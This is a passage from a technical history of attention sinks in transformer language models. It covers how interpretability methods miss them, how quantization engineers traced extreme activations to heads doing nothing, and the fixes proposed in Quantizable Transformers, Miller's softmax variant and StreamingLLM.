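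A second technique in the same study preserves constants by design. To test whether their 26 heads were enough, Wang and colleagues switched off all the others by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with random names. They noted that this removes information that varies and keeps information that is constant. They didn't set the outputs to zero because zero is an arbitrary value, later components might rely on a head's average output as an "implicit bias term", and doing so had given noisy results.

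At position zero, a head's average output is the same as its actual output, so switching the head off there changes nothing. The reduced model kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name, but the first token was still intact in every layer. Heads outside the circuit that attend to the first token also kept adding their usual output. The study's completeness criterion requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike even when one switches off further parts of both. It uses the same averages, so it can't detect a missing constant either.

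Gradient methods have a related weakness. Elhage and colleagues noted that when an induction head attends very confidently to one token, softmax is saturated and the gradient on that token's key becomes small. The same arithmetic applies to a sink. The derivative of the first token's attention weight with respect to its own score is

$$\frac{\partial A_0}{\partial s_0} = A_0\,(1 - A_0)$$

which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. A method that assigns credit by gradients therefore gives the sink's key less credit as the sink takes more of the attention.

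This doesn't make the circuit for names wrong. Wang and colleagues asked how GPT-2 chooses "Mary" over "John", and something that is the same whichever name is right can't explain that choice, even if it is necessary. They deliberately kept grammatical information constant for the same reason. A circuit that included everything necessary would contain most of the model. For example, switching off the first MLP layer alone reversed the model's preference, but the researchers left the MLP layers for later work and still learned a good deal about how attention heads handle names.

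Such a circuit can leave out things the computation needs. An engineer who used it to decide which tokens a running model can discard would see no reason to keep the first one. Testing whether the model needs a constant requires removing or changing it. The noisy results from setting outputs to zero may partly have reflected a dependence on constants, but the study didn't investigate them further.

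### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

Anthropic's later method for tracing circuits, the attribution graph, also leaves out most of what a sink does. Its nodes are features, directions in a model's internal vectors that often have a recognizable meaning, such as "this is a first name". Researchers find them by training a second network to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features. The graph's edges show how strongly one feature influences another on a particular prompt.

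To make these influences simple sums, the method freezes the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2021. It takes the attention weights from a normal run and treats them as constants. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give a formula for the part of an edge that passes through attention in a single layer. In the notation used here, for a source feature at token $j$ and a target feature at token $i$, it is

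$$\sum_{h} A^{h}_{ij}\; a_j\, a_i \left(f_j\, W^{V,h}\, W^{O,h} \cdot f_i\right)$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads, and the two features have directions $f_j$ and $f_i$ and activations $a_j$ and $a_i$. The expression in brackets measures how much of the target feature the head writes when it copies the source feature.

A sink adds its own small value vector to a head's output and reduces the attention left for the other tokens. The formula captures the first effect, which is close to zero. The weights $A^h_{ij}$ already reflect the second, and the method takes those weights as given, so the graph doesn't show how much stronger the head's other edges would be without the sink.

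Kamath and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and say that it made the original graphs useless for many prompts. In one example, the prompt mentions visits to "Aunt Sally", and the model later has to complete "Aunt". The original graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which showed that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but didn't explain why it attended there.

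### Anthropic's work on attention patterns in 2025 and 2026

Explaining why heads attend where they do then became a goal in its own right. In *Progress on Attention*, a report of preliminary results, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called this their biggest remaining question. Most of the methods they had tried couldn't answer it even in principle, because they took the attention patterns from the original model or looked only at the output of attention. Their most direct attempt broke a head's queries and keys into paired features, added up the scores from all the pairs, and applied softmax to reproduce the head's attention pattern. With the simplest kind of feature, they struggled to match the patterns well, and nearly all of the contribution came from around a thousand features related to induction. They divided the study of attention into six questions, none of which is about sinks.

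Kamath and colleagues instead split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the attended token. At the second "Aunt" in the example, heads that carry the answer search both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only in the attention computation of the relevant heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

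The method also includes terms for a constant bias on the query side. In a similar prompt about an "Aunt Mary Sue", such a term pairs with general features for names, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is. A sink's high score could show up in the same way, as a large term between the query-side bias and some feature of the first token. The paper's case studies cover repetition, opposites, multiple-choice questions and checking whether a statement is correct, but none of them is about a sink.

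In one of these case studies, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, judges whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the color to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they don't. Changing "yellow" features to "red" ones made the first group "stop attending", as a caption puts it, and flipped the answer from yes to no. But softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, so the weight that left "banana" had to go to other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues don't discuss which. They do acknowledge that their method explains individual scores, while the attention pattern depends on competition between the scores at all positions. The information about the competing tokens is available, but a researcher has to look through it by hand.

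In *HeadVis* (May 2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues released a tool for studying what an attention head does across a wide range of text instead of on a single task. The tool shows examples of a head's attention, ranks the tokens the head attends to most, and breaks down its attention scores and outputs into features. One head turned out to have three unrelated jobs. It connects the two parts of a year such as 1776, connects the pieces of long words, and helps measure the width of a line.

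One of the tool's views tends to exclude sinks. To check whether a head has several functions, it selects the token pairs that produce the head's largest outputs and looks for clusters among them. Attention to a sink's short value vector produces little output, so the view will rarely select pairs that involve a sink. This makes sense for finding out what a head does when it is active, and Elhage and colleagues made the same choice with their value-weighted diagrams.

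Another case study shows why a token's lack of content isn't enough to identify it as a sink. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head at "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", gave 87% of its attention to an unrelated "a" that looked like a resting position. An earlier head had stored information about Zambia there, and the later head responded to the mismatch between the two countries. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 8%. The case study follows only this connection, so it doesn't show which other tokens received the attention that "a" lost.

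Luger and colleagues list this kind of gap among the open problems. A head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A's keys higher scores than B's, and they would like to know how often heads do so. They have studied only one pair of tokens at a time, so they write that any logic that depends on competition between keys "would be invisible to us". The induction head of 2021 follows such a rule, attending to a match if there is one and otherwise to the first token.

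## 2021 to mid-2023: Quantization engineers find the cost and the cause

While circuit researchers treated the first token as a resting position, engineers who wanted to run language models on cheaper hardware found that a few extreme values inside the models made it hard to store the models' numbers in 8 bits. To explain these values, the engineers returned to the no-op that Clark and colleagues had proposed in 2019, and found a reason why softmax makes it produce extreme values.

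### What one large value costs

A model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs at least 350 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per number. Quantization means storing a network's numbers and computing with them in fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers. Using 8-bit integers halves the memory and can nearly double the speed of matrix multiplication. To get the speedup, engineers have to quantize both the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it reads a text.

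An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so many different numbers have to share one. The usual rule, as Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, describe it, divides every number by a step size $\Delta$ and rounds to the nearest integer:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|x|}{127}, \qquad \bar{x} = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{\Delta}\right)$$

Multiplying $\bar{x}$ by $\Delta$ gives an approximation of $x$. The largest value sets the step for all the others. If the largest value is 735, the step is about 5.8, and if it is 20, the step is about 0.16. Both maxima come from versions of BERT discussed below.

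| Original value | Recovered if the largest value is 735 | Recovered if the largest value is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 5.79 | 5.04 |

With a maximum of 735, every number between about −2.9 and 2.9 rounds to zero. If most activations are in that range, most of the information is lost.

One could choose a smaller step and cut the extreme values down to fit, but models turn out to depend on those values. Another option is a separate step for each coordinate, which would confine the damage to the coordinates with extreme values. The difficulty is that a matrix multiplication adds up products over all coordinates. With one step for the weights and one for the activations, the hardware can add up integers and rescale once at the end:

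$$\sum_j w_j x_j \approx \Delta_w \Delta_x \sum_j \bar{w}_j \bar{x}_j$$

If every coordinate $j$ has its own step, $\Delta_x$ can't be factored out of the sum, and the hardware has to rescale each term. This loses much of the speed gained by using integers.

### Outliers at the separator token

In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort of the chip company Qualcomm quantized BERT to 8 bits, and its average score on eight language tasks fell from 83.06 to 71.03. With 8-bit weights and full-precision activations, the score was 83.23, so the drop came from quantizing the activations.

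To find the activations responsible, they left one kind at a time at full precision and quantized the rest. This made a large difference only for the residual stream just after an MLP layer has added its output, where it raised accuracy on one task from 42.67% to 82.56%. In the worst layers, the MLP's output was far larger in a few coordinates than in the others, and these outliers tended to occur at SEP, BERT's separator token.

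In an appendix, Bondarenko and colleagues considered why the outliers exist. Using Vig's visualization tool on a head in layer 11, they saw that most tokens attended to SEP because their queries strongly matched its key in a few coordinates. Vig had noticed the same kind of match in 2019 but had not identified where SEP got its distinctive key. The outliers in the residual stream were now a candidate source. Bondarenko and colleagues cited Clark and colleagues for the idea that attention to SEP is a no-op, and suggested that this attention helps the model predict text while the outliers "merely help to facilitate this behavior".

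The link was plausible, but it was based on one head and one text. The researchers didn't explain why a head would need such extreme values to do nothing. They loosely attributed the values to large layers and to long training with nothing to keep activations small.

Most of the paper is about making quantization work anyway. Keeping 22% of the activations at 16 bits brought the average score back to 82.43. Sorting the coordinates by range and giving each of six groups its own quantization step did about as well, at 82.45. Training the model further with simulated rounding raised the score to 83.26, slightly above the original, but required labeled data and more computation.

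### Workarounds for larger models

Quantization became harder as models grew. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that with simple 8-bit quantization, a 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 19.08, worse than the 14.59 of a model half its size. At full precision, the larger model was better, at 12.45 against 13.30.

LLM.int8() defined outliers as activations with a magnitude of at least 6 that recurred in the same coordinate across many layers and positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, outliers affected every layer and about 75% of positions. A text of 2,048 tokens had about 150,000 outliers, all in just six coordinates.

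LLM.int8() therefore splits each matrix multiplication in two. Let $O$ be the set of outlier dimensions. Leaving out the separate steps that the method uses for each row and column, the product is

$$\sum_{j \in O} w_j x_j \;+\; \Delta_w \Delta_x \sum_{j \notin O} \bar{w}_j \bar{x}_j$$

The hardware computes the first sum in 16 bits and the second in 8 bits. More than 99.9% of the values are in the second sum, so the model still needs only about half the memory. With this split, the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity returned to 12.45.

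Dettmers and colleagues also tested what the outliers do by setting them to zero just before each attention layer. The largest attention weight fell from about 40% to about 20% on average. When they let the change carry through the whole model, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random coordinates instead raised perplexity by 0.1%.

"LLM.int8()" concludes that the outliers are critical for attention but does not examine which tokens received the largest weights. In many heads of a GPT-style model, the first token receives the most weight, so the experiment may have partly removed attention sinks. The evidence for this is indirect. The paper's threshold of 6 selects values at most positions in the text, whereas massive activations are much larger and occur at only a few tokens, though the same coordinate could contain both.

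Splitting the multiplication is hard to implement efficiently and could slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues looked for a method that used integers throughout. They first confirmed that the difficulty came from differences between coordinates. At 16 bits, the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model from Meta, averaged 69.5% on four tests. Its average fell to about 33% when all activations shared one step, and giving each token its own step didn't help. In a simulation where each coordinate had its own step, the average was 69.4%.

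SmoothQuant gets part of that benefit without changing the hardware's arithmetic. It divides each activation coordinate $x_j$ by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the weights that read it by the same factor, so the product stays the same:

$$w_j x_j = (s_j w_j)\,\frac{x_j}{s_j}, \qquad s_j = \frac{(\max|x_j|)^{\alpha}}{(\max|w_j|)^{1-\alpha}}$$

The setting $\alpha$ determines how much of the difficulty moves into the weights, and 0.5 worked for most models. Suppose an ordinary coordinate peaks at 1, an outlier dimension peaks at 100, and the weights for both peak at 1. Before smoothing, the ordinary coordinate gets only two or three of the 256 levels. With $\alpha = 0.5$, smoothing divides the outlier dimension's activations by 10 and multiplies its weights by 10, so both peak at 10. The ordinary coordinate then gets about 26 levels. The other weights drop from 256 levels to about 26, a loss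 they can tolerate.

This works because the outliers stay in the same coordinates from one text to the next, so engineers can compute the factors in advance and fold them into earlier layers. The method let them run the 175-billion-parameter version of OPT in 8 bits with almost no loss of accuracy. Engineers can use it without knowing why the outliers exist. The paper's first author, Guangxuan Xiao, was also first author of the paper that named attention sinks, which appeared less than a year later.

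### The same outliers in research on how models work

Researchers mainly interested in understanding models had also found the outliers. Three of the four researchers who sorted BERT's attention maps into types in 2019 later co-wrote *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021). The paper searched for coordinates where the scale and bias parameters of layer normalization were unusually large in at least half the layers. It found two in the base version of BERT, numbers 308 and 381.

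Setting these parameters to zero in all 12 layers changed 48 of BERT's roughly 110 million parameters. The model's loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, and its perplexity from about 10 to about 93. Zeroing 48 randomly chosen parameters of the same kind raised the loss only to 2.31. When the researchers trained a smaller BERT from scratch, an outlier dimension appeared after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the model's predictions began to improve.

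Kovaleva and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why the outliers emerge. They suggested that someone could use the outliers to sabotage a model by changing very few weights. They didn't connect the outliers to the vertical stripes at SEP, although three of the researchers had helped to describe both.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues made that connection a year later in a follow-up, *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022). They zeroed BERT's two outlier dimensions and plotted the attention maps of layer 10 for an example text, and the vertical stripes disappeared. This was stronger evidence than the single head in the Qualcomm appendix because it came from an intervention. Still, zeroing the outliers badly damages the whole model, so the stripes might have disappeared for other reasons.

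The researchers also found that tokens that are common in the training data tend to have larger values in these coordinates. They concluded that future training methods should deal better with the uneven frequency of words. The link to frequency may help explain which tokens get large values, but not what the model gains from the stripes.

The outliers contradicted Anthropic's 2021 framework, which had argued that no coordinate of the residual stream should be special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) began with the results of Dettmers and colleagues. They called what the outliers are for the obvious question, but investigated why the outliers line up with single coordinates.

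They worked with a model of 200 million parameters and tested three possible causes:

- **Layer normalization.** They replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. The outliers remained.
- **Limited numerical precision.** They trained a model in which a fixed random rotation separates the residual stream from the layers that read and write it. The residual stream then had no special coordinates, but the vectors inside the layers did. The model performed as well as before, so it didn't need special coordinates in the residual stream.
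- **The training algorithm.** Adam, the standard optimizer, rescales the update for each parameter separately, so it treats the coordinates differently from other directions. They provisionally blamed Adam because they had ruled out the alternatives, and didn't train a model with another optimizer.

Their question matters for quantization because the 8-bit problem depends on the vector's alignment as well as its size. Suppose a vector has a single large coordinate of 735, in a residual stream of 768 coordinates like BERT's. If the same length were spread evenly over all the coordinates, each would be only about 27, and the 8-bit step would shrink from 5.8 to about 0.2. But explaining the alignment doesn't explain why a model makes such a large vector. Elhage and colleagues also didn't connect the outliers to attention or to the first token, even though the 2021 framework had described heads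 that attend to that token by default.

### From a no-op to extreme activations

In June 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm returned to the question from their 2021 appendix. In *Quantizable Transformers*, they recorded the outliers in the MLP outputs of BERT's layers 10 and 11. More than 97% were at SEP tokens, full stops and commas. They occurred in only seven coordinates, including 308 and 381, the two from *BERT Busters*.

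They then examined heads in those layers. One head gave nearly all its attention to SEP, full stops and commas. Its value vectors for those tokens were small, so it added almost nothing to the residual stream. On other texts, it gave some attention to ordinary words and updated only some tokens. The researchers chose this head because coordinate 180, which had the most outliers, falls in the third block of 64 coordinates, which they matched to head 3. That reasoning is doubtful, since each head in BERT takes all 768 coordinates as input through its learned matrices. But they reported similar patterns in several heads.

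A vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of small patches, behaved similarly. Its outliers appeared mostly at uninformative patches, often in the background, and a head in the next layer attended mostly to those patches. The cause was therefore less likely to be specific to language or to the SEP token.

The researchers credited the no-op idea to Clark and colleagues and to the 2019 study by Kovaleva and colleagues. The second credit is generous, as that study traced the stripes to BERT's original training without proposing that they do nothing. What Bondarenko and colleagues added was an argument in four steps for why a no-op leads to outliers:

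1. To leave a token's representation unchanged, a head puts most of its attention on tokens with little information, whose value vectors the model can learn to make small.
2. Softmax gives other tokens a weight near zero only if their scores are far below the highest one, and never a weight of exactly zero.
3. Layer normalization shrinks large values before the attention layer reads them. To produce a wide gap after normalization, the MLP in the previous layer has to write extremely large values.
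4. Because the unwanted weights never reach zero, training continues to push for a wider gap. The outliers therefore keep growing the longer the model trains.

The third step explains how the values can become so extreme. If one of 768 coordinates is 100 and the rest are 1, the simple normalization used in Llama models turns the 100 into 26.7. If the large coordinate starts at 735, it ends up at 27.7. Raising it more than sevenfold therefore adds only 4% after normalization, although it also shrinks the other coordinates from 0.27 to 0.04. Widening the gap slightly may thus require much larger outliers.

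A model could also widen the gap by enlarging the matrices that produce queries and keys, so the third step doesn't prove that outliers are necessary. Researchers can still test the argument by training models whose heads have a way to do nothing that doesn't require a wide gap in scores. If the argument is right, these models should have smaller outliers.

### Clipped softmax and gated attention

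Bondarenko and colleagues tested this with two changes to attention. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then cuts them off at the ends:

$$\mathrm{clipped\_softmax}(x) = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x) + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\; \gamma \le 0$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, a weight $p$ becomes $1.03p - 0.03$, and any weight below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero. The weights no longer have to sum to one. If 128 tokens, the longest text in the BERT training, all have equal scores, softmax gives each a weight of 0.8%, and clipping cuts it to zero. The head then outputs zero without a sink. Clipping also removes the pressure in the fourth step, because a weight clipped to zero passes back no gradient.

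Gated attention leaves softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

$$o_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(G(x_i)\big) \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $G$ is a small learned function of the attending token's vector, and each head has its own. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An input of −4.6 reduces the head's output to 1% of its size, however long the text is. A sink's score has to exceed those of 1,000 ordinary tokens by about 11.5 to reduce their combined share of attention to 1%.

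The researchers trained BERT and a 125-million-parameter version of OPT from scratch with each kind of attention, then quantized the weights and nearly all activations to 8 bits. The second column below gives the largest value in the output of an attention layer, averaged over the test texts.

| Model and attention | Largest activation | Perplexity at full precision | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
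| BERT, ordinary | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| BERT, clipped softmax | 20 | 4.41 | 4.55 |
| BERT, gated | 39 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT, ordinary | 88 | 15.96 | 39.46 |
| OPT, clipped softmax | 63 | 16.29 | 37.22 |
| OPT, gated | 8.7 | 15.55 | 16.02 |

With either change, BERT could be quantized to 8 bits with almost no loss of performance. Stronger clipping reduced the outliers more. The largest activation was 407 with $\gamma = -0.005$, 198 with −0.01 and 39 with −0.015. With clipping only at the upper end, which lets a weight be exactly one but not exactly zero, the largest activation was 741. This is good evidence that the outliers come from the difficulty of producing zeros, since both kinds of clipping alter softmax but only the kind that allows exact zeros reduces the outliers.

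The gate also supports this explanation. It doesn't change softmax or its gradients, so the outliers shrink even if the pressure in the fourth step remains. Both successful changes give a head an easier way to output almost nothing.

Clipped softmax hardly helped OPT, and the researchers had no explanation. The causal mask may be the reason. In OPT, the tenth token can attend to only ten tokens, so an even split gives each of them 10%. That is far above this experiment's clipping threshold of about 2.3%, so clipping would not set these weights to zero, and early tokens would still need a sink. BERT doesn't have this problem because every token can attend to the whole text.

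The OPT results also show that the largest activation is an imperfect guide to how well a model can be quantized. The three OPT models in the table were trained with a penalty on the scale parameters of layer normalization. Without the penalty, ordinary OPT had a much larger maximum activation, 340, but a better 8-bit perplexity, 21.18. The number and distribution of large values also matter.

Gating solved the problem less completely in a larger model. In a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, it reduced 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, while full-precision perplexity was about 12. Bondarenko and colleagues lacked the resources to test much larger models or longer training, but expected the same effect in those cases. Two years later, Qiu and colleagues used gates in a 15-billion-parameter model.

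### Adding one to the denominator

Miller came to the subject in July 2023 from reading papers on quantization, and considered *Quantizable Transformers* the best analysis of the outliers. The post *Attention Is Off By One* accepts its diagnosis but proposes a simpler remedy:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If all the scores are far below zero, all the weights approach zero and the head outputs almost nothing. The ratios between the weights stay the same, so a head with a high score for a relevant token behaves almost as before.

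Since $e^0 = 1$, the extra one in the denominator of Miller's formula acts like an additional token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero, so the formula has a built-in attention sink. For 1,000 ordinary tokens together to get only 1% of the weight, each has to score about −11.5. The gap is as wide as with a real sink, but the model can lower all the scores together, so no real token needs an extreme key.

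Miller rejected both Qualcomm proposals. Miller objected to clipped softmax because a clipped weight has zero gradient, so training gets no signal to correct it. The new formula always has a gradient, which Miller considered an advantage. But Bondarenko and colleagues argue that the outliers grow because the gradient never reaches zero. If they are right about the fourth step, the new formula might still push scores steadily further below zero. Only an experiment could show whether this would produce outliers, because that depends on how a model lowers its scores.

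The simplest gate in the Qualcomm experiments added about 9,400 parameters to BERT's 109 million, far fewer than the millions cited in the objection to gates. Miller also described the 97% figure as applying to whitespace and punctuation in large language models generally, although it was a result about SEP, full stops and commas in BERT.

Another objection is that heads may not need the change. A head can do almost nothing by spreading its attention evenly if the value vectors point in unrelated directions, because they then largely cancel. The average of 1,000 such vectors has only about 3% of their typical length. But the average of ten has about 32%, and any component that the vectors share doesn't cancel at all. Ran-Milo later proved that this way of doing nothing isn't good enough for at least one task.

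PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, already had an option for a built-in empty token, which added a key and value of zero to attention.

Miller ran no experiments, but claimed to be "99.44% sure" that the formula would solve the outlier problem and invited readers to test it. The post suggests doing so without changing any attention code, by putting a vector of zeros in front of every text and training a model without biases or anything else that would alter that vector. Its key and value are then zero in every layer, so it has a score of 0 with every query, which adds exactly one to each denominator and nothing to the output. The researchers who named attention sinks included this variant in a pre-training experiment later that year.

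## Late 2023: Streaming text and image models expose the same behaviour

In the summer of 2023, three teams that included researchers at Meta encountered attention sinks while working on problems unrelated to quantization. Two wanted language models to keep working on texts much longer than those in their training data, and the third wanted image models with internal maps clean enough to use for locating objects.

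### The KV cache and the sliding window

A language model generates one token at a time. At each step, every attention head uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. These don't change as the text grows, because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to later ones. Engineers therefore store them in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

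The cache grows with the text. Slides by Xiao and colleagues work out how much memory each token takes in Llama-2-7B at 16 bits per number:

$$32 \text{ layers} \times 32 \text{ heads} \times 128 \text{ numbers} \times 2 \text{ vectors} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.5 \text{ MB}$$

Caching four 32,000-token conversations takes 64 GB in total, while the model's weights take only about 14 GB. Even with enough memory to cache every token, Llama-2's predictions break down on texts much longer than 4,096 tokens, the maximum length it was trained on.

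A sliding window seems to solve both problems. The cache keeps only the most recent tokens, say 1,024, and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives, so memory use and time per token stay constant. The model can't use the dropped tokens, but recent text should usually be enough to write a fluent next sentence.

### Dropping the first token

Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens.

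| What the cache keeps | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 5,641 |
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first four and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

With the plain window, perplexity rose sharply as soon as the text outgrew the cache, when the model had lost only its first token or so. Keeping four tokens from the start of the book prevented this, even though they could hardly help predict a word tens of thousands of tokens later.

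The softmax formula explains why. Let $A_0$ be the first token's attention weight, $v_0$ its value vector and $\bar{o}$ the average of the other tokens' value vectors, weighted by the attention they receive. The head's output is

$$o = A_0\, v_0 + (1 - A_0)\,\bar{o}$$

Without the first token, the remaining weights have to sum to one, so the output becomes $\bar{o}$. If $v_0$ is close to zero, the output grows by a factor of $1/(1 - A_0)$. In the earlier example, where the first token gets 99% of the attention, that factor is 100. If the first token got only half the attention, the output would double.

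In Llama-2-7B, the last token of a 4,096-token text often gave the first token more than half of its attention in every layer except the bottom two. Dropping the first token therefore makes many heads write too much at the same time, and later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

The oldest token left in the window can't take over as the sink, because the model computed its key when that token was in the middle of the text, so the key isn't one that nearly all queries match. Engineers already had a slow way to avoid this problem, which was to discard the cache for every new token and process the recent tokens again. Perplexity stays low with this method, presumably because the oldest token in the window is now at position zero and becomes a sink.

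### StreamingLLM

Xiao and colleagues' own method, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens and slides the window over the rest. It also renumbers the tokens by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model is about to process token 9, the eight tokens get positions 0 to 7. The sink therefore never appears further away than it did in training. (MIT News' *A new way to let AI chatbots converse all day without crashing* describes the opposite rule, under which tokens keep their original numbers.)

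With this method, models from four families kept a stable perplexity over 4 million tokens. According to MIT News, the method took 65 milliseconds to generate a new token with a cache of 4,096 tokens, compared with 1,411 milliseconds when recomputing the window.

The researchers also gave the chat version of Llama-2-70B a long series of school science questions in one continuous stream. It answered 91.37% of the easier set correctly with StreamingLLM and 0.12% with a plain window. It scored 91.29% when given each question separately.

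Hugging Face's *Attention Sinks in LLMs for endless fluency* reports a separate test in which Llama-2-7B wrote up to 10,000 tokens. With a plain window of 1,024 tokens, it lost fluency after about 1,000 and produced hundreds of line breaks mixed with strings of capital letters. With four sink tokens, it stayed fluent to the end.

StreamingLLM doesn't extend the model's memory, however. In one test, the answer to each question appeared a fixed distance back in the text. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 85.8% when the answer was 460 tokens back and zero when it was 2,300 tokens back.

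Other models depended on the first token to very different degrees. The columns below show perplexity for different numbers of initial tokens kept in the cache. The total cache size was 4,096 tokens for Llama-2 and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
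| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Falcon and Pythia got clearly worse without the first token but didn't collapse. Xiao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Heads in these models may give the first token less attention, which would make $1/(1 - A_0)$ smaller, or the ordinary tokens' value vectors may partly cancel.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that one or two initial tokens are usually not enough, but in their table this is true only of Llama-2. They suggested that models use several sinks because their training texts lack a consistent first token. Llama-2's training data has a start marker before each paragraph, but the developers cut the text into chunks afterwards, so an almost random token ends up at position zero. This explanation is plausible for Llama-2, but the researchers believed that the other models also lacked a consistent first token, and those models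 recovered fully with one initial token.

### Training with a dedicated sink

To test the idea, they trained three models with 160 million parameters from scratch. The first was an ordinary model. The second used Miller's softmax, which they called "Zero Sink" and treated as equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are zero. The third had an extra token with a learned vector at the start of every training text. They then measured each model's perplexity on a long text while keeping different numbers of initial tokens in a cache of 1,024 tokens.

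| Model | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero Sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The learned token worked as intended, since it was the only sink token that had to be kept in the cache. It had little effect on scores on seven ordinary benchmarks. But the model still needed a sink, and without the learned token it did far worse than the ordinary model. Another model, trained with two learned tokens, came to rely on both. Its perplexity was 25.73 with only one of them in the cache and 18.05 with both.

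The ordinary model performed fairly well with one initial token, and adding a second improved its perplexity by only 0.44. The evidence for a dedicated token is therefore a small difference in a small model.

Zero Sink did worse than the learned token when the cache kept only one initial token. This may be because its score is fixed at zero, so a head has to push the ordinary tokens' scores far below that, whereas a learned token can have a high score. It may also have been easier for the model to keep using the first real tokens as well. The experiment didn't settle Miller's main claim, about outliers, because the researchers measured perplexity and not the size of the activations.

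### Position and softmax

Xiao and colleagues drew two conclusions about the cause of sinks. One was that the first tokens matter because of their position, not their meaning. The line breaks support this because they worked almost as well as the book's opening words. However, line breaks sometimes become sinks elsewhere in a text, so four random nouns would have been a harder test.

They attributed the importance of position to the causal mask but didn't test this, for example by training a model with a different mask. In an appendix, BERT's attention maps for one sentence show SEP as the sink in most layers. BERT has no causal mask, so this is evidence that the mask can't be the whole explanation.

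They also concluded that sinks exist because softmax makes the weights sum to one, much as Bondarenko and colleagues had argued in June. Zero Sink partly tested this, because the real tokens' weights in that model don't have to sum to one. The model still did better with some of the first real tokens in the cache, which suggests that the sum-to-one rule isn't the only reason for using real tokens as sinks. If it were, the zero token should have been enough.

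The experiments also didn't establish that the sink is a no-op. Whether it is depends on what heads copy from the first token, and Xiao and colleagues measured attention weights but not value vectors. They attributed the collapse to the loss of a large term in the softmax denominator, but that explanation is sufficient only if the lost value vector was unimportant.

### How the discovery happened

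In *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an August 2025 account from MIT HAN Lab, Guangxuan Xiao describes the work as an internship project at Meta. The account dates from the week OpenAI released open models with a built-in sink. Xiao's task was to make a language model handle conversations longer than those it was trained on. The sliding window was the obvious solution, but it unexpectedly failed. Xiao then plotted Llama-2's attention maps and saw the stripe at the first tokens.

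The name "attention sink" comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node with incoming connections but no outgoing ones. The analogy describes where attention goes and doesn't imply that the token's value vector is small.

The 2023 paper and the 2025 account credit different predecessors. In the paper, Xiao and colleagues wrote that quantization researchers had made "a similar observation", and cited *SmoothQuant* and *Quantizable Transformers*. That description fits *Quantizable Transformers* much better, because *SmoothQuant* doesn't explain the outliers.

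They reported BERT's heavy attention to SEP as their own finding and did not cite Clark and colleagues, who had measured it four years earlier. They also did not cite Vig and Belinkov's "null attention" or the resting position that Elhage and colleagues had described in 2021.

In the 2025 account, Xiao acknowledges that the phenomenon "wasn't entirely new" and quotes the BERT study, including its mention of a no-op. The account cites Miller but not Bondarenko and colleagues, whose analysis Miller built on.

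### LM-Infinite

In August 2023, a month before StreamingLLM, Han, Wang and colleagues published a very similar remedy in *LM-Infinite*. They too wanted models to process texts longer than those in training. On scientific papers, the unmodified Llama-2's perplexity rose from 3.8 at 4,000 tokens to about 8,500 at 8,000.

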